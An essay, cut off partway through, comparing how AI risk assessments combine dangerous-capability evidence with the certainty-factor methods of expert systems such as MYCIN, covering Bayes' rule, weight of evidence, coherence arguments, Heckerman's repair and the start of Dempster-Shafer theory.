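# Whether AI risk scores repeat the evidence-combination errors of expert systems

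## Evidence, scores and what it means to combine them coherently

An AI risk score is a number, band or named level that sums up how dangerous someone judges an AI model to be. Developers, outside evaluators and standards groups build these scores from evidence as different as test results, trials with human participants, and the opinions of specialists who have tried to misuse the model. In the 1970s and 1980s, the builders of expert systems, programs that reasoned from hand-written rules, also had to combine uncertain evidence into one conclusion. The best known of these programs was MYCIN, which advised doctors on bacterial infections. Critics later showed that the methods of that period were inconsistent or relied on assumptions that rarely held. Whether AI risk scores go wrong in the same way is a question about probability.

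### Five findings and one level

In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a system card (the safety document that accompanies a release) for Claude Mythos 5.1. The company had to decide whether the model crossed a threshold called CB-1. A model crosses this threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. The company had five main findings as evidence.

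- Specialists worked out catastrophic scenarios with the model and graded its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median grade was 2. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0.
- In a tabletop exercise, five PhD-level biologists, each working with an expert in language models, planned a defence against an engineered crop pathogen. Graders could not reliably tell the generalists' plans from the plant specialists'.
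- On two long virology tasks the model scored 0.81 and 0.87. Anything above 0.80 counts as notable.
- On the Virology Capabilities Test, a multiple-choice exam with images, it scored 0.58. Human experts averaged 0.221.
- In a test of designing DNA fragments that evade the screening at gene-synthesis companies, it met all the criteria for 1 pathogen out of 10. Even the lower of the two levels of concern requires all ten.

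Most of this evidence suggests that the model crosses the CB-1 threshold. The screening test suggests otherwise, though Anthropic doubts that it measures anything of practical importance, and the chemists disagree with each other. Anthropic concluded that the results "support the assessment that the model's capabilities may cross" CB-1, added that nobody could say so with full confidence, and applied the threshold's safeguards anyway. It went from the findings to this conclusion in one sentence and gave no figures for how much each finding affected its judgement.

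Findings like these come from dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can cause severe harm or help someone cause it. According to CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from a Washington think tank, a capability becomes dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. Evaluators therefore need to measure what the model adds to what a particular actor already has. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from an industry body, describes three common designs. Evaluators compare a new model with an older one already assessed, test for a skill that experts regard as a bottleneck, or simulate a long stretch of an attack with and without the model. Anthropic used comparison in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. It treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities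 but not the more advanced ones needed for novel weapons, partly because the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, reported in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) that it found mixed changes on its biology benchmarks and no distinct step up from earlier OpenAI models.

A risk scoring rubric is a written rule that turns graded findings about an AI system into a number, band or level of risk. One component of such a rubric is a grading scale, like the one Anthropic gave its specialists for uplift. On that scale, 0 means nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search, 2 means specific information that saves an expert meaningful time, and 4 means rare insights on a par with a world-leading expert. A separate scale for feasibility runs from 0, for fundamental errors across several steps, to 3, for a credible plan from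 end to end. The numbers give an order, but whether it is valid to average them is a separate question. Someone must then use the grades and test scores to decide on a risk level. The Frontier Model Forum describes this step as analysis that combines expert judgement with broader context. There is no standard procedure for it, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds a notable lack of stable scientific consensus in the field.

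### Bayes' rule in odds form

Probability theory has a procedure for combining evidence. Let H be the hypothesis that the model gives a novice material help towards a severe harm. Suppose an assessor gives H a probability of 10% before any testing. This is the prior, and the probability after the assessor takes the evidence into account is the posterior. The two are connected by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a finding is if H is true than if H is false. If 60% of models that give material help would pass a certain test, and 20% of models that don't would also pass, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 3.

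The arithmetic is simplest in odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), so 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Bayes' rule then reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A finding that triples the odds raises them from 1/9 to 1/3, which is a probability of 25%. A second independent finding of the same strength raises the probability to 50%, and a third such finding raises it to 75%.

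Taking logarithms replaces multiplication with addition, which is easier. In *Weight of Evidence*, the statistician I. J. Good defines the weight of evidence that a finding E gives to H as the logarithm of the ratio P(E | H) / P(E | not-H), where P(E | H) is the probability of E if H is true. The rule becomes "initial log-odds plus weight of evidence = final log-odds". Alan Turing used this in codebreaking in 1941 and named the unit the ban, after the town of Banbury, where the sheets of paper he used were printed. A tenth of a ban, the deciban, corresponds to a ratio of about 5/4, and Good reckons it is about the smallest weight of evidence people can perceive. A ratio of 3 is worth 4.8 decibans. The prior of 10% is −9.5 decibans, so two such findings exactly cancel it.

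| Independent findings for H | Total weight (decibans) | Odds on H | Probability of H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| 1 | 4.8 | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| 2 | 9.5 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 14.3 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| 4 | 19.1 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 5 | 23.9 | 27 to 1 | 96% |

The weight column rises in equal steps, but the same finding raises the probability by 15 percentage points at the top of the table, 25 in the middle and 6 at the bottom. A rubric that adds a fixed number of percentage points per finding therefore can't be right in general. Good uses a similar example against philosophers who measured support by the difference between posterior and prior. By that measure, a rise from 1/2 to 3/4 is equal to a rise from 3/4 to certainty, and adding the same 0.25 to a prior of 0.9 would give an impossible probability of 1.15.

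In the example, 40% of helpful models and 80% of unhelpful ones would fail the test, so a failure halves the odds on H. One pass and one failure together leave H at about 14%. Turing found that the expected factor in favour of a wrong hypothesis is 1. Good illustrates this with a die that may be loaded to show a six one third of the time. A six doubles the odds on loading, and any other face multiplies them by 4/5. If the die is fair, the average factor is 1/6 × 2 + 5/6 × 4/5 = 1. For an unhelpful model taking the test above, it is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1. So if a pass raises the probability of H, a failure has to lower it. An assessor who adds points for a pass but leaves the score alone after a failure is not following Bayes' rule.

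Multiplying the ratios assumes conditional independence, meaning that once the truth of H is fixed, one finding doesn't change the probability of another. Good requires this both given H and given not-H. The findings can still be related through H. In the example, a pass on the first test raises the chance of a pass on the second from 24% to 30% because it makes H more probable. The condition excludes any other link. If the second test reuses the first test's questions, a second pass is certain whether or not H is true. Its ratio is then 1 and the probability of H stays at 25%, whereas treating the tests as independent would give 50%. Real pairs of tests, such as the two long virology tasks, probably fall somewhere in between. Bayes' rule can handle them, provided the assessor judges each new ratio given the findings already counted.

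Likelihood ratios are hard to obtain. CSIS describes a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. That figure compares two groups of participants, whereas a likelihood ratio would compare how probable this result is if the model brings novices materially closer to real harm with how probable it is if the model doesn't. A model might well improve written protocols without helping anyone complete the laboratory work, in which case the result is weaker evidence for H than a likelihood ratio of 4.7 would be.

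CSIS also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants, which found that models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether participants completed the whole sequence of steps. That result should count against H for those models, and how much depends on how often a trial of that size would miss a real effect. It is weaker evidence against H for newer models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examines the participants' transcripts, finds that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, and reports that accuracy has risen since.

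Small panels raise a similar difficulty. On the separate threshold for novel weapons, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that Anthropic relied mostly on exercises that may have involved fewer than ten experts, three of them for chemistry. The three chemists disagreed so widely that it is hard to argue for a ratio far from 1 in either direction.

Good suggests that people should find it easier, at least in legal cases, to judge the ratio than the two probabilities separately. To check their judgements, they can split the evidence into pieces, imagine that it had arrived in another order, and see whether the judgements still agree. The prior is also difficult to set because it depends on the population chosen. An accused person's initial probability of guilt is far smaller for a random member of the human race than for a resident of the town where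 the crime took place. Similarly, an assessor who asks how often "a model" gives novices material help has to decide which models to count.

### Coherence, and an argument for it

Degrees of belief are coherent if they obey the rules of probability. No probability is negative, a certainty has probability 1, and the probabilities of incompatible alternatives add up, so the same information cannot support two conflicting degrees of belief. An assessor who accepts the 10% prior, the ratios of 3 and their independence, but gives H a probability of 40% after two findings, has made a mistake somewhere.

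The classic argument for coherence, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, uses bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives a minimal example. Someone who believes a statement and its denial each to degree 0.51 will pay 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the statement is true and 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it is false. Together the tickets cost $1.02 and pay $1 whether the statement is true or false. A set of bets that guarantees a loss like this is called a "Dutch book".

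The same thing can happen to a risk team that works through one file of evidence by two routes, gets 25% for H by one and 50% by the other, and treats both as fair prices. A trader can buy a $1 ticket on H from the team at 25 cents and sell it back at 50, so the team loses 25 cents whether or not H is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the general theorem: for any betting odds that break the rules of probability, some set of bets guarantees a loss to one side. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955, showing that if the odds obey the rules, no finite set of bets can guarantee such a loss.

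The main reservation about the betting argument is that nobody has to bet. An incoherent team can refuse the trader's bets, and it would be guaranteed a profit if a trader took the opposite side of each one. Betting odds may also be a poor guide to what people believe. Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, objects that the argument ties beliefs to preferences, which do not clearly belong to the theory of knowledge.

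These objections seem right about the money. They have less force if the sure loss is only a symptom, and the complaint is that the team has given two answers to one question. Mahtani (2015), in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, develops a reading of that sort, modelled on the definition of logical inconsistency, and the argument for the probability axioms succeeds on that reading. Mahtani leaves open whether there is also a sound argument for conditionalization, the rule that on learning E one should adopt the probability one previously gave to H on the supposition of E. That gap matters less for a risk assessment, because the assessor usually has all the findings at once. The axioms alone, given the prior, the ratios and independence, imply that H has a probability of 50% given two findings.

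However, coherence is a weak requirement. An assessor who starts at 1% and accepts the same two findings ends at about 8%, and is just as coherent as the one who ends at 50%. Determining which starting probability is right requires knowledge of models and of novices.

### Three things a score may express

Some scores express how probable something is. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) consists largely of claims about probability, for instance that one kind of hidden misalignment is "very unlikely" in its models. ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international safety standard that Ziosi and colleagues use as their guide, defines risk in terms of the probability and severity of harm, so a score that measures risk in that sense depends partly on a probability.

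A score may also express how strongly the evidence points to a hypothesis. Turing's codebreakers used "score" for their running total of decibans, and Good notes that they took the difference between this quantity and a probability for granted eighteen years before Karl Popper presented it as a philosophical finding. The difference is easy to lose in a risk report. Two findings, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, are the same evidence for an assessor who starts at 1% and one who starts at 10%, but they raise the probability of H to about 8% for the first and 50% for the second. The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld, commenting on Good's paper, recalls that John Maynard Keynes used "weight" in another sense, for the total amount of evidence, favourable and unfavourable. An assessor at 50% after two tests and one at 50% after forty hold the same odds, but the first has much more reason to keep testing.

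A score can also be an index, which summarises several qualities using weights that somebody chose. For example, an evaluator might double the uplift grade and add the feasibility grade, so that a model with grades of 2 and 3 respectively scores 7. The score ranks models by how bad they look on this weighted mix. It contains no hypothesis, prior or likelihood ratio, so Bayes' rule doesn't apply to it. People can object to the weights, or to adding ordinal grades. But the charge of combining evidence invalidly applies directly only to scores that express probability or strength of evidence. An index becomes open to that charge when someone interprets it as a chance of disaster, or writes a policy that treats it as one.

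Assigning a model a risk level that triggers safeguards can reflect a decision as well as a belief. Good points out that the appropriate action usually depends on both probabilities and utilities, meaning how good or bad the outcomes are. A developer who treats a model as over the threshold when the probability of H is 25% may be coherent, because missing a weapon is so much worse than adding an unnecessary filter. Anthropic's cautious handling of Mythos 5.1 therefore doesn't show whether its arithmetic was right.

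The first question about any rubric, capability determination or risk report is therefore which of these its score expresses. If it expresses probability or strength of evidence, two more questions follow. The first is whether the score changes as Bayes' rule requires when findings overlap, when a test comes out negative and when the prior is low, or whether it makes the errors that the expert systems made in those cases. The second is whether any such errors have led anyone to make a worse decision.

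## Certainty factors in MYCIN and the objections to them

MYCIN's designers meant the certainty factor to express strength of evidence, but in practice it also served as a probability and occasionally as a warning about dangerous infections. Much of the criticism starts from this mixture of uses. Edward Shortliffe, Bruce Buchanan and their colleagues at Stanford built the program in the 1970s to diagnose and treat infections of the blood and, later, meningitis. They interviewed specialists and wrote down their knowledge as rules of the form "if this evidence, then this hypothesis". For example, a rule might be that if a bacterium is gram-positive (it holds a certain stain) and grows in clumps, there is evidence that it is *Staphylococcus*. By 1984 there were about 500 rules. The program started from a hypothesis, looked for rules that could support it, and asked the doctor for the facts those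 rules needed.

### Why the designers set Bayes' rule aside

The specialists seldom offered certainties. They said that a set of observations "suggests" or "lends credence to" a conclusion, according to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter of the designers' 1984 retrospective on the project. Each rule therefore needed a strength, and the program needed a way to combine strengths when several rules supported the same hypothesis. The team first thought of using probabilities and Bayes' rule, as most diagnostic programs of the time did.

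Adams (1976), in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, a formal critique of MYCIN's method, concedes that nobody had enough data to estimate the probabilities accurately, and that a realistic application needed an unmanageable number of them even if the findings were independent. The existing Bayesian programs also relied on doubtful assumptions. Heckerman's later overview, *The Certainty-Factor Model*, explains that they assumed a patient had exactly one of the possible diseases and that symptoms were conditionally independent given each disease.

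Shortliffe and Buchanan hoped to avoid both difficulties. Some of the team also wanted to avoid trying the experts' patience, so they preferred a method that required one number per rule from a specialist to a sounder one that required two or more.

### Belief, disbelief and the combining rules

Suppose a doctor gives a hypothesis h the probability P(h), and so disbelieves it to the degree 1 − P(h). A finding e that raises the probability to P(h | e) removes part of the disbelief. Shortliffe and Buchanan called the proportion it removes the measure of belief, MB. They defined a measure of disbelief, MD, for findings that lower the probability, and the certainty factor, CF, as the difference between the two:

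MB = [P(h | e) − P(h)] / [1 − P(h)] if e raises the probability of h, otherwise 0

MD = [P(h) − P(h | e)] / P(h) if e lowers the probability of h, otherwise 0

CF = MB − MD

A factor of 1 means that the finding proves h, −1 that it disproves h, and 0 that it makes no difference. In the earlier example, H is the hypothesis that an AI model gives a novice material help towards a severe harm. A pass on the test raises the probability of H from 10% to 25%. This removes 15 of the 90 percentage points of disbelief, so the pass has a certainty factor of 1/6, or about 0.17.

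In practice the specialists didn't calculate factors from probabilities. They attached a number directly to each rule, and the program combined the numbers. If two rules supported the same hypothesis with positive factors x and y, the combined factor was

x + y − xy

The second finding reduces the doubt left by the first in proportion to its own factor, so factors of 0.5 and 0.9 combine to 0.95. MYCIN combined contrary findings the same way into a total measure of disbelief (MD), which it subtracted from the total measure of belief (MB).

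MYCIN multiplied certainty factors when it chained rules. If evidence supported an intermediate hypothesis with factor x, and that hypothesis supported h with factor y, then the evidence supported h with factor xy. The program treated negative values of x as zero and also ignored values below 0.2, to avoid pursuing weakly supported hypotheses. When a rule required several conditions together, the program used the smallest of their factors, and when any one condition was enough, it used the largest.

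The same knowledge could produce different certainty factors depending on how it was written as rules. Suppose A, B and C each support D with a factor of 0.4, and all three are certainly true. A single rule, "if A or B or C, then D", gives D a factor of 0.4, while three separate rules give it 0.784. The designers acknowledged that the two versions should agree but didn't think the difference would matter much in practice.

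The subtraction of MD from MB did matter in practice. If eight or nine rules support a hypothesis with factors between 0.4 and 0.8, their combined MB comes to about 0.999, since x + y − xy approaches 1 but can't pass it. One contrary rule with a strength of 0.8 then leaves 0.999 − 0.8 = 0.199. This is just below the 0.2 cutoff, so a single finding has cancelled all the others, and more supporting rules can't help because the MB has almost no room left to rise. The designers report that this occasionally led MYCIN to incorrect conclusions. In about 1977 Bill van Melle changed the rule for opposed evidence in EMYCIN, the general-purpose shell that grew out of MYCIN:

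CF = (x + y) / (1 − min(|x|, |y|)) if x and y have opposite signs

The same evidence now gives 0.199/0.2, or 0.995. When the evidence is nearly balanced, such as 0.55 against −0.5, the result is 0.1, so the change mostly protects conclusions that have a lot of support. The change also let the program keep one running total instead of two.

### What the original definition does to the running example

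Van Melle did not change the rule for combining findings that agree. The table applies this rule to independent passes, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, starting from a prior of 10%. The probability that corresponds to a positive certainty factor is the prior plus the factor times the initial disbelief, which is 1 minus the prior.

| Passes | CF from MYCIN's rule | Probability of H it implies | Probability by Bayes' rule | CF the definition requires |
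|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 25% | 25% | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 37.5% | 50% | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 48% | 75% | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 57% | 90% | 0.89 |

The method is 12.5 points too low with two passes and 27 points too low with three. The error comes from storing 1/6 with the rule and reusing it regardless of the evidence already counted, not from the formula x + y − xy. The second pass raises H from 25% to 50%, which removes a third of the remaining disbelief, so its correct factor is 1/3. Combining 1/6 and 1/3 with the formula gives 0.44, as the definition requires.

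The method handles conflicting findings even less well. A failure halves the odds, so one pass and one failure should still raise the probability of H to about 14%. Under the original definition, the failure has an MD of 0.47 and the pass an MB of only 0.17. The difference is −0.31, which implies a probability of about 7%, so the method counts evidence that favours H as evidence against it. Van Melle's rule doesn't help, because it gives −0.37.

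Adams found the assumption behind these errors by working out when MYCIN's rule for agreeing findings would follow from probability theory. It follows if the findings are independent both among the cases where H is false and in the population as a whole. In the example, 24% of AI models pass any one test. If passes were independent across all models, 5.76% would pass two tests, but the true figure is 7.2% because the helpful models tend to pass both. Applying Bayes' rule to the negation of H with 5.76% instead of 7.2% gives the negation a probability of 62.5%, which leaves 37.5% for H, exactly MYCIN's figure. So the method goes wrong whenever both findings bear on the hypothesis, which is the only time anyone would want to combine them.

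Adams also showed that experts can't choose their numbers freely if the findings are independent among the cases where h is true as well. A specialist writing rules one at a time would have no reason to suspect this constraint. Suppose h has a prior of 1/11 and one finding has an MB of 0.7. Any other finding must then have an MB below 0.04, or the probability of h given both findings would exceed 1. If one finding proves h, no other independent finding can have any diagnostic value.

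### A number that ranks the less probable hypothesis higher

MYCIN also used certainty factors to rank hypotheses and decide which ones to act on. Adams gives an example in which this ranking is wrong. The probability of one hypothesis rises from 0.8 to 0.9, which removes half of the remaining disbelief and gives a certainty factor of 0.5. The probability of another rises from 0.2 to 0.8, which gives a factor of 0.75. The second hypothesis therefore ranks higher even though it is less probable. Adams notes that equal priors would prevent such reversals, but a doctor rarely has equal priors for a common infection and a rare one.

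The ranking is right as a measure of evidence, since the odds on the first hypothesis rose by a factor of 2.25 and the odds on the second by a factor of 16. The error is to read it as a ranking of probability. *Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty in Artificial Intelligence Research*, a mid-1980s paper by Horvitz and Heckerman, treats this as a general confusion in the field between changes in belief and absolute belief. It discusses INTERNIST-1, another influential medical program, alongside MYCIN. Better combining rules can't fix the error, because a factor that leaves out the prior isn't enough to determine which of two hypotheses is more probable.

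### Heckerman's repair

Shortliffe and Buchanan wanted the order of the findings to make no difference, and their combining rules satisfy this, but their definition of certainty factors does not. Heckerman (1985), in *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, starts a hypothesis at 40% and applies one finding with a factor of 0.7 and another with a factor of −0.5. If the favourable finding comes first, the probability rises to 82% and then falls to 41%. If the unfavourable one comes first, it falls to 20% and then rises to 76%. The results differ because the definition measures favourable findings relative to the distance to 1 and unfavourable findings relative to the distance to 0, and each finding changes those distances. Van der Gaag (1988), in *The Certainty Factor Model and its Basis in Probability Theory*, likewise concludes that only some parts of the model are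 consistent with the foundation its designers proposed.

Since the definition and the rules conflict, one of them has to go. Heckerman kept the properties that the designers wanted from the rules and asked which definitions would satisfy them. Order and grouping must not matter, a factor of 0 must change nothing, equal and opposite factors must cancel, and the number for a finding must not depend on the findings already counted. Any quantity that meets these conditions and depends on the prior and posterior turns out to be an increasing function of the likelihood ratio. There are infinitely many such functions, and one of them reproduces MYCIN's combining rules exactly. With λ for the likelihood ratio, it is

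CF = 1 − 1/λ if λ is at least 1, and CF = λ − 1 if λ is less than 1

Suppose two agreeing findings have likelihood ratios λ₁ and λ₂ and certainty factors x and y. Then 1 − x = 1/λ₁ and 1 − y = 1/λ₂. MYCIN combines the factors as x + y − xy, and 1 minus that is (1 − x)(1 − y) = 1/(λ₁λ₂). The combined factor therefore corresponds to the ratio λ₁λ₂, the product that Bayes' rule requires.

A pass with a ratio of 3 now has a factor of 2/3 instead of 1/6. Two passes combine to 8/9, a ratio of 9, which raises the probability of H from 10% to 50%. Three passes combine to 26/27, a ratio of 27, which raises it to 75%. For a pass and a failure, van Melle's rule combines 2/3 and −1/2 into 1/3, a ratio of 1.5, which gives H the correct probability of 14%. MYCIN's original subtraction would have given 12%. Van Melle changed the rule because the program was dropping good hypotheses, and the new version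 happens to be exact under the new definition.

The repaired certainty factor is the weight of evidence rescaled to the range from −1 to 1. It is coherent if several conditions hold. The findings must be conditionally independent given the hypothesis and given its negation. The rules must form a tree, with no two routes from the same evidence to the same conclusion. A user who wants a probability must still supply a prior. The experts must also give the right kind of number. MYCIN's builders had asked them questions such as "Given E how strongly do you believe in H?", which invites a posterior probability. Heckerman suggests asking the expert to assume the hypothesis has a 50% probability and to say what its probability would be after the finding. An answer of 75% means odds of 3 to 1, and because the starting odds were even, the likelihood ratio is 3.

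Chained rules fit probability theory less well. Adams had already found no natural set of assumptions under which MYCIN's multiplication was correct. Heckerman gives the example of a person who loves parties, which supports the hypothesis that they are an extrovert (0.8), and likes solo backpacking, which counts against it (−0.5). Being an extrovert supports doing social work (0.4), and not being one counts against it (−0.4). Given both facts about the person, MYCIN's factor for social work is 0.24 and one of the probabilistic versions gives 0.2. Given only the backpacking, the probabilistic version gives −0.2 but MYCIN gives 0, because it ignored whatever followed from an intermediate hypothesis being false. Heckerman's 1985 paper concludes that the chaining rule can't have a probabilistic interpretation, whereas the later overview calls it a close approximation. How close depends on what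 follows if the intermediate hypothesis is false. If its being false counts against the conclusion about as strongly as its being true counts in favour, as in this example, the two methods agree for positive evidence about the intermediate hypothesis and diverge for negative evidence. If its being false makes almost no difference, as MYCIN assumed, they agree for negative evidence and diverge as the evidence becomes more positive.

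### Why uncertain rules don't stand alone

In *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems*, Heckerman and Horvitz (1986) argue that the need for conditional independence undermines the main attraction of expert systems, which was that a programmer could add or delete a rule without touching the others. They point out that a programmer can add a rule without rewriting the existing ones, but the existing rules may no longer be correct.

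A logical rule holds however one learned its premise and whatever else one knows. If two lines are parallel, for example, they don't intersect. The strength of an uncertain rule can depend on both. *On the Expressiveness of Rule-based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty* (Heckerman and Horvitz, 1987) gives an example with three jars of jelly beans. One holds a white bean and a black bean, one holds two white beans, and one holds two black beans. Somebody draws from an unknown jar, replacing the bean each time. A black bean on the first draw leaves the probability of the mixed jar at one third, so the rule "if black, then mixed jar" deserves a factor of 0. If a white bean has already been drawn, a black one proves that the jar is mixed, so the same rule deserves a factor of 1, and no single factor is right in both cases.

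In another of their examples, taken from Kim and Pearl, a neighbour phones Mr. Holmes to say that his burglar alarm is ringing, which makes a burglary more probable. On the way home, Holmes hears on the radio that there has been an earthquake, which could also have set off the alarm, so a burglary becomes less probable. The right strength for the rule "if alarm, then burglary" therefore depends on whether he has heard the news. One could write a separate rule for every combination of observations, but the number of rules grows exponentially with the number of clues. Evaluators of AI models face the same problem when a high test score could come from either real skill or test questions that leaked into the training data. Evidence of a leak should reduce the weight of the score, but a rule that assigns a fixed number of points to a high score cannot do this.

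In a related error, the certainty-factor method overcounts evidence that has a common source. Heckerman's overview borrows an example from Max Henrion, in which radio, television and newspapers all report thousands of deaths from the Chernobyl disaster. If all three reports come from one telephone interview, they are worth little more than a single report, but the method counts them as three separate ones. It also undercounts evidence that is negatively correlated.

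The undercounting in the running example does not reliably offset this overcounting, because the size of MYCIN's discount depends on the prior, not on how much the tests overlap. In that example, if the second test merely repeats the first, the right answer is 25%, and MYCIN's 37.5% is closer to it than the 50% that comes from treating the tests as independent. But starting from 50%, two passes give 87.5% by MYCIN's method and 90% by Bayes' rule for independent findings, so the discount is very small. Starting from 1%, the two methods give about 5% and 8%. An evaluator who wants to allow for overlap therefore has to estimate it.

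### Three or more hypotheses

A stricter limit applies when there are more than two possible hypotheses. PROSPECTOR, an expert system for mineral exploration, used likelihood ratios explicitly, and its designers, Duda, Hart and Nilsson, assumed that findings were independent given a hypothesis and given its negation. In 1981 Pednault, Zucker and Muresan concluded that if this assumption holds for every hypothesis in a set of three or more, exactly one of which is true, then no finding can change the probability of any of them. Glymour refuted this in 1985 with a rather special counterexample in which one finding was impossible under all hypotheses but one.

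Johnson (1985), in *Independence and Bayesian Updating Methods*, showed that the original claim is false even without such special cases, but that a nearly as damaging result holds. Suppose there are more than two hypotheses, exactly one of which is true, and the findings are independent given each hypothesis and given its negation. Then at most one finding can change the probability of any given hypothesis. That finding can differ between hypotheses. Johnson constructs a case with four hypotheses in which one finding affects only the first two and another affects only the last two.

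The proof begins with two findings, E₁ and E₂, and n hypotheses. Writing out the independence conditions for each hypothesis and adding up the n equations gives

(n − 2) P(E₁) P(E₂) = (n − 2) P(E₁ and E₂)

With two hypotheses both sides are zero, and nothing follows. With three or more, one can divide by n − 2, and the findings turn out to be independent outright. Putting that back into the equation for a single hypothesis Hᵢ gives

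[P(E₁) − P(E₁ | Hᵢ)] × [P(E₂) − P(E₂ | Hᵢ)] = 0

One of the brackets must be zero, so either E₁ or E₂ is irrelevant to Hᵢ. The same argument applies to any two findings in a longer list.

The intuitive reason is that the negation of a hypothesis is a mixture of alternatives. Suppose a model's true risk level is equally likely to be low, medium or high, and that models at these levels pass a given test 20%, 50% and 80% of the time. Suppose also that the tests are independent at each level. Among models that are not high-risk, 35% pass any one test. But a not-high-risk model that has passed once is more likely to be medium than low, so its chance of passing again is 41%. Multiplying likelihood ratios for "high" against "not high" uses 35% for every pass. After two passes, this gives "high" a probability of 72% instead of the correct 69%. After five, it gives 97% instead of 91%, so the probability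 left for "not high" is about a third of what it should be.

The theorem therefore doesn't mean that the errors are always large, and it isn't an argument against Bayes' rule. Johnson advises keeping the assumption that pieces of evidence are independent given each hypothesis, which is often reasonable, and dropping the assumption that they are independent given its negation. For example, if two instruments measure the same quantity with separate errors, their readings are independent given the true value but dependent given only that the value is not 7. With the first assumption alone, an assessor can calculate the probabilities of all the levels together. MYCIN's rules couldn't do this because they updated each hypothesis separately. Heckerman notes the irony that they therefore made stronger assumptions than the simple Bayesian programs they were meant to improve on.

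### The designers' replies

Shortliffe had listed several of Adams's objections in an internal memo in January 1976, before Adams's paper appeared. He outlined five alternative models in the memo and favoured one that used prior probabilities. According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, the team never implemented that model, partly for lack of time but mostly because MYCIN was already making good decisions.

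In e-mails from the following month, reprinted in the chapter, the team argued about modularity ten years before Heckerman and Horvitz published on it. Victor Yu, who was writing the meningitis rules, had given many of them factors of 0.05 to 0.2, expecting the small pieces of evidence to add up. Bill Clancey objected that nobody could assign a fact a weight independent of the whole context, and that some combinations of these facts would make no medical sense. Yu answered that he had separated the premises because he believed they were independent. Jan Aikins worried that specialists elsewhere would reject numbers that had a precise meaning: "by defining our CF's at all rigorously, we're inviting disagreement." Such worries may explain why vague scores survive, but they don't justify trusting them.

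MYCIN's designers defended leaving out priors by arguing that, when there are many competing hypotheses and no information, each has a small prior. The certainty factor is then close to the posterior probability (the gap is always smaller than the prior), and serious ranking reversals can't occur. This argument works for identifying an organism, which was MYCIN's main task. But the designers admit that they used the same method for yes-or-no questions, where one answer must have a prior of at least 0.5. Whether an AI model crosses a capability threshold is also a yes-or-no question.

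The designers also point out that MYCIN didn't have to choose a single best diagnosis. It assembled a group of leading hypotheses and looked for treatment that would cover them, so ranking them in the wrong order often made no difference. Adams, too, thought the program probably escaped its theoretical problems because its chains of reasoning were short and its hypotheses simple. The designers add that for most questions only one rule reached a conclusion, so there was nothing to combine. This is a reasonable defence of MYCIN, but it doesn't support using the method where the whole task is to combine evidence, as it is for a developer with five conflicting findings about one threshold.

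The most revealing admission is that the numbers had no single meaning. A factor of 0.2 might mean that a finding raised the probability by a fifth, or that the expert who wrote the rule was only 20% sure of any connection. It might also reflect how harmful a mistake would be. In patients with burns, the specialists gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas*, although several other organisms could cause the infection, because it is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics. Doctors have good reason to treat for a dangerous organism even when it is fairly improbable. But once a factor includes the danger, nobody can recover the strength of the evidence from it, so Heckerman's repair, which needs a likelihood ratio, cannot be applied.

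In 1984, MYCIN's designers described certainty factors as part of a "somewhat groping effort" to cope with the limits of probability theory. They had come to think that Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer had solved many of the same problems with a theory that included several features of the designers' model as special cases. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, Shortliffe and Heckerman, the model's leading critic, later described its theoretical and practical limitations and recommended belief networks, which represent the dependencies among findings explicitly, as the better approach.

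## Dempster's rule and the dispute over belief functions

The theory of belief functions, which MYCIN's designers had come to admire by 1984, starts from the objection that a single probability has to represent both ignorance and evenly balanced evidence. Suppose again that H is the hypothesis that an AI model gives a novice material help towards a severe harm. An assessor might give H a probability of 50% for an untested model, and the same 50% after forty evenly balanced tests. The figure doesn't show the difference, though a Bayesian can record it separately.

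The statistician Arthur Dempster published the mathematics behind belief functions in the 1960s, and Glenn Shafer turned it into a general theory in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence* (1976). *The Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*, Gordon and Shortliffe's chapter in the MYCIN retrospective, explains why the theory appealed to people who built medical programs. A stain may show that a bacterium is gram-negative without indicating which gram-negative organism it is. A Bayesian with no other information might spread the probability evenly over those organisms. Shafer objected that this treats ignorance as if it were equal certainty about each one.

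### Mass, belief and plausibility

In Shafer's theory, an assessor divides one unit of belief into shares called masses. With two hypotheses, some mass can go to H, some to not-H, and the rest to "H or not-H", which commits the assessor to nothing. The belief in H is the mass that supports H outright. Its plausibility is everything that doesn't count against it:

Bel(H) = m(H)

Pl(H) = 1 − Bel(not-H) = m(H) + m(H or not-H)

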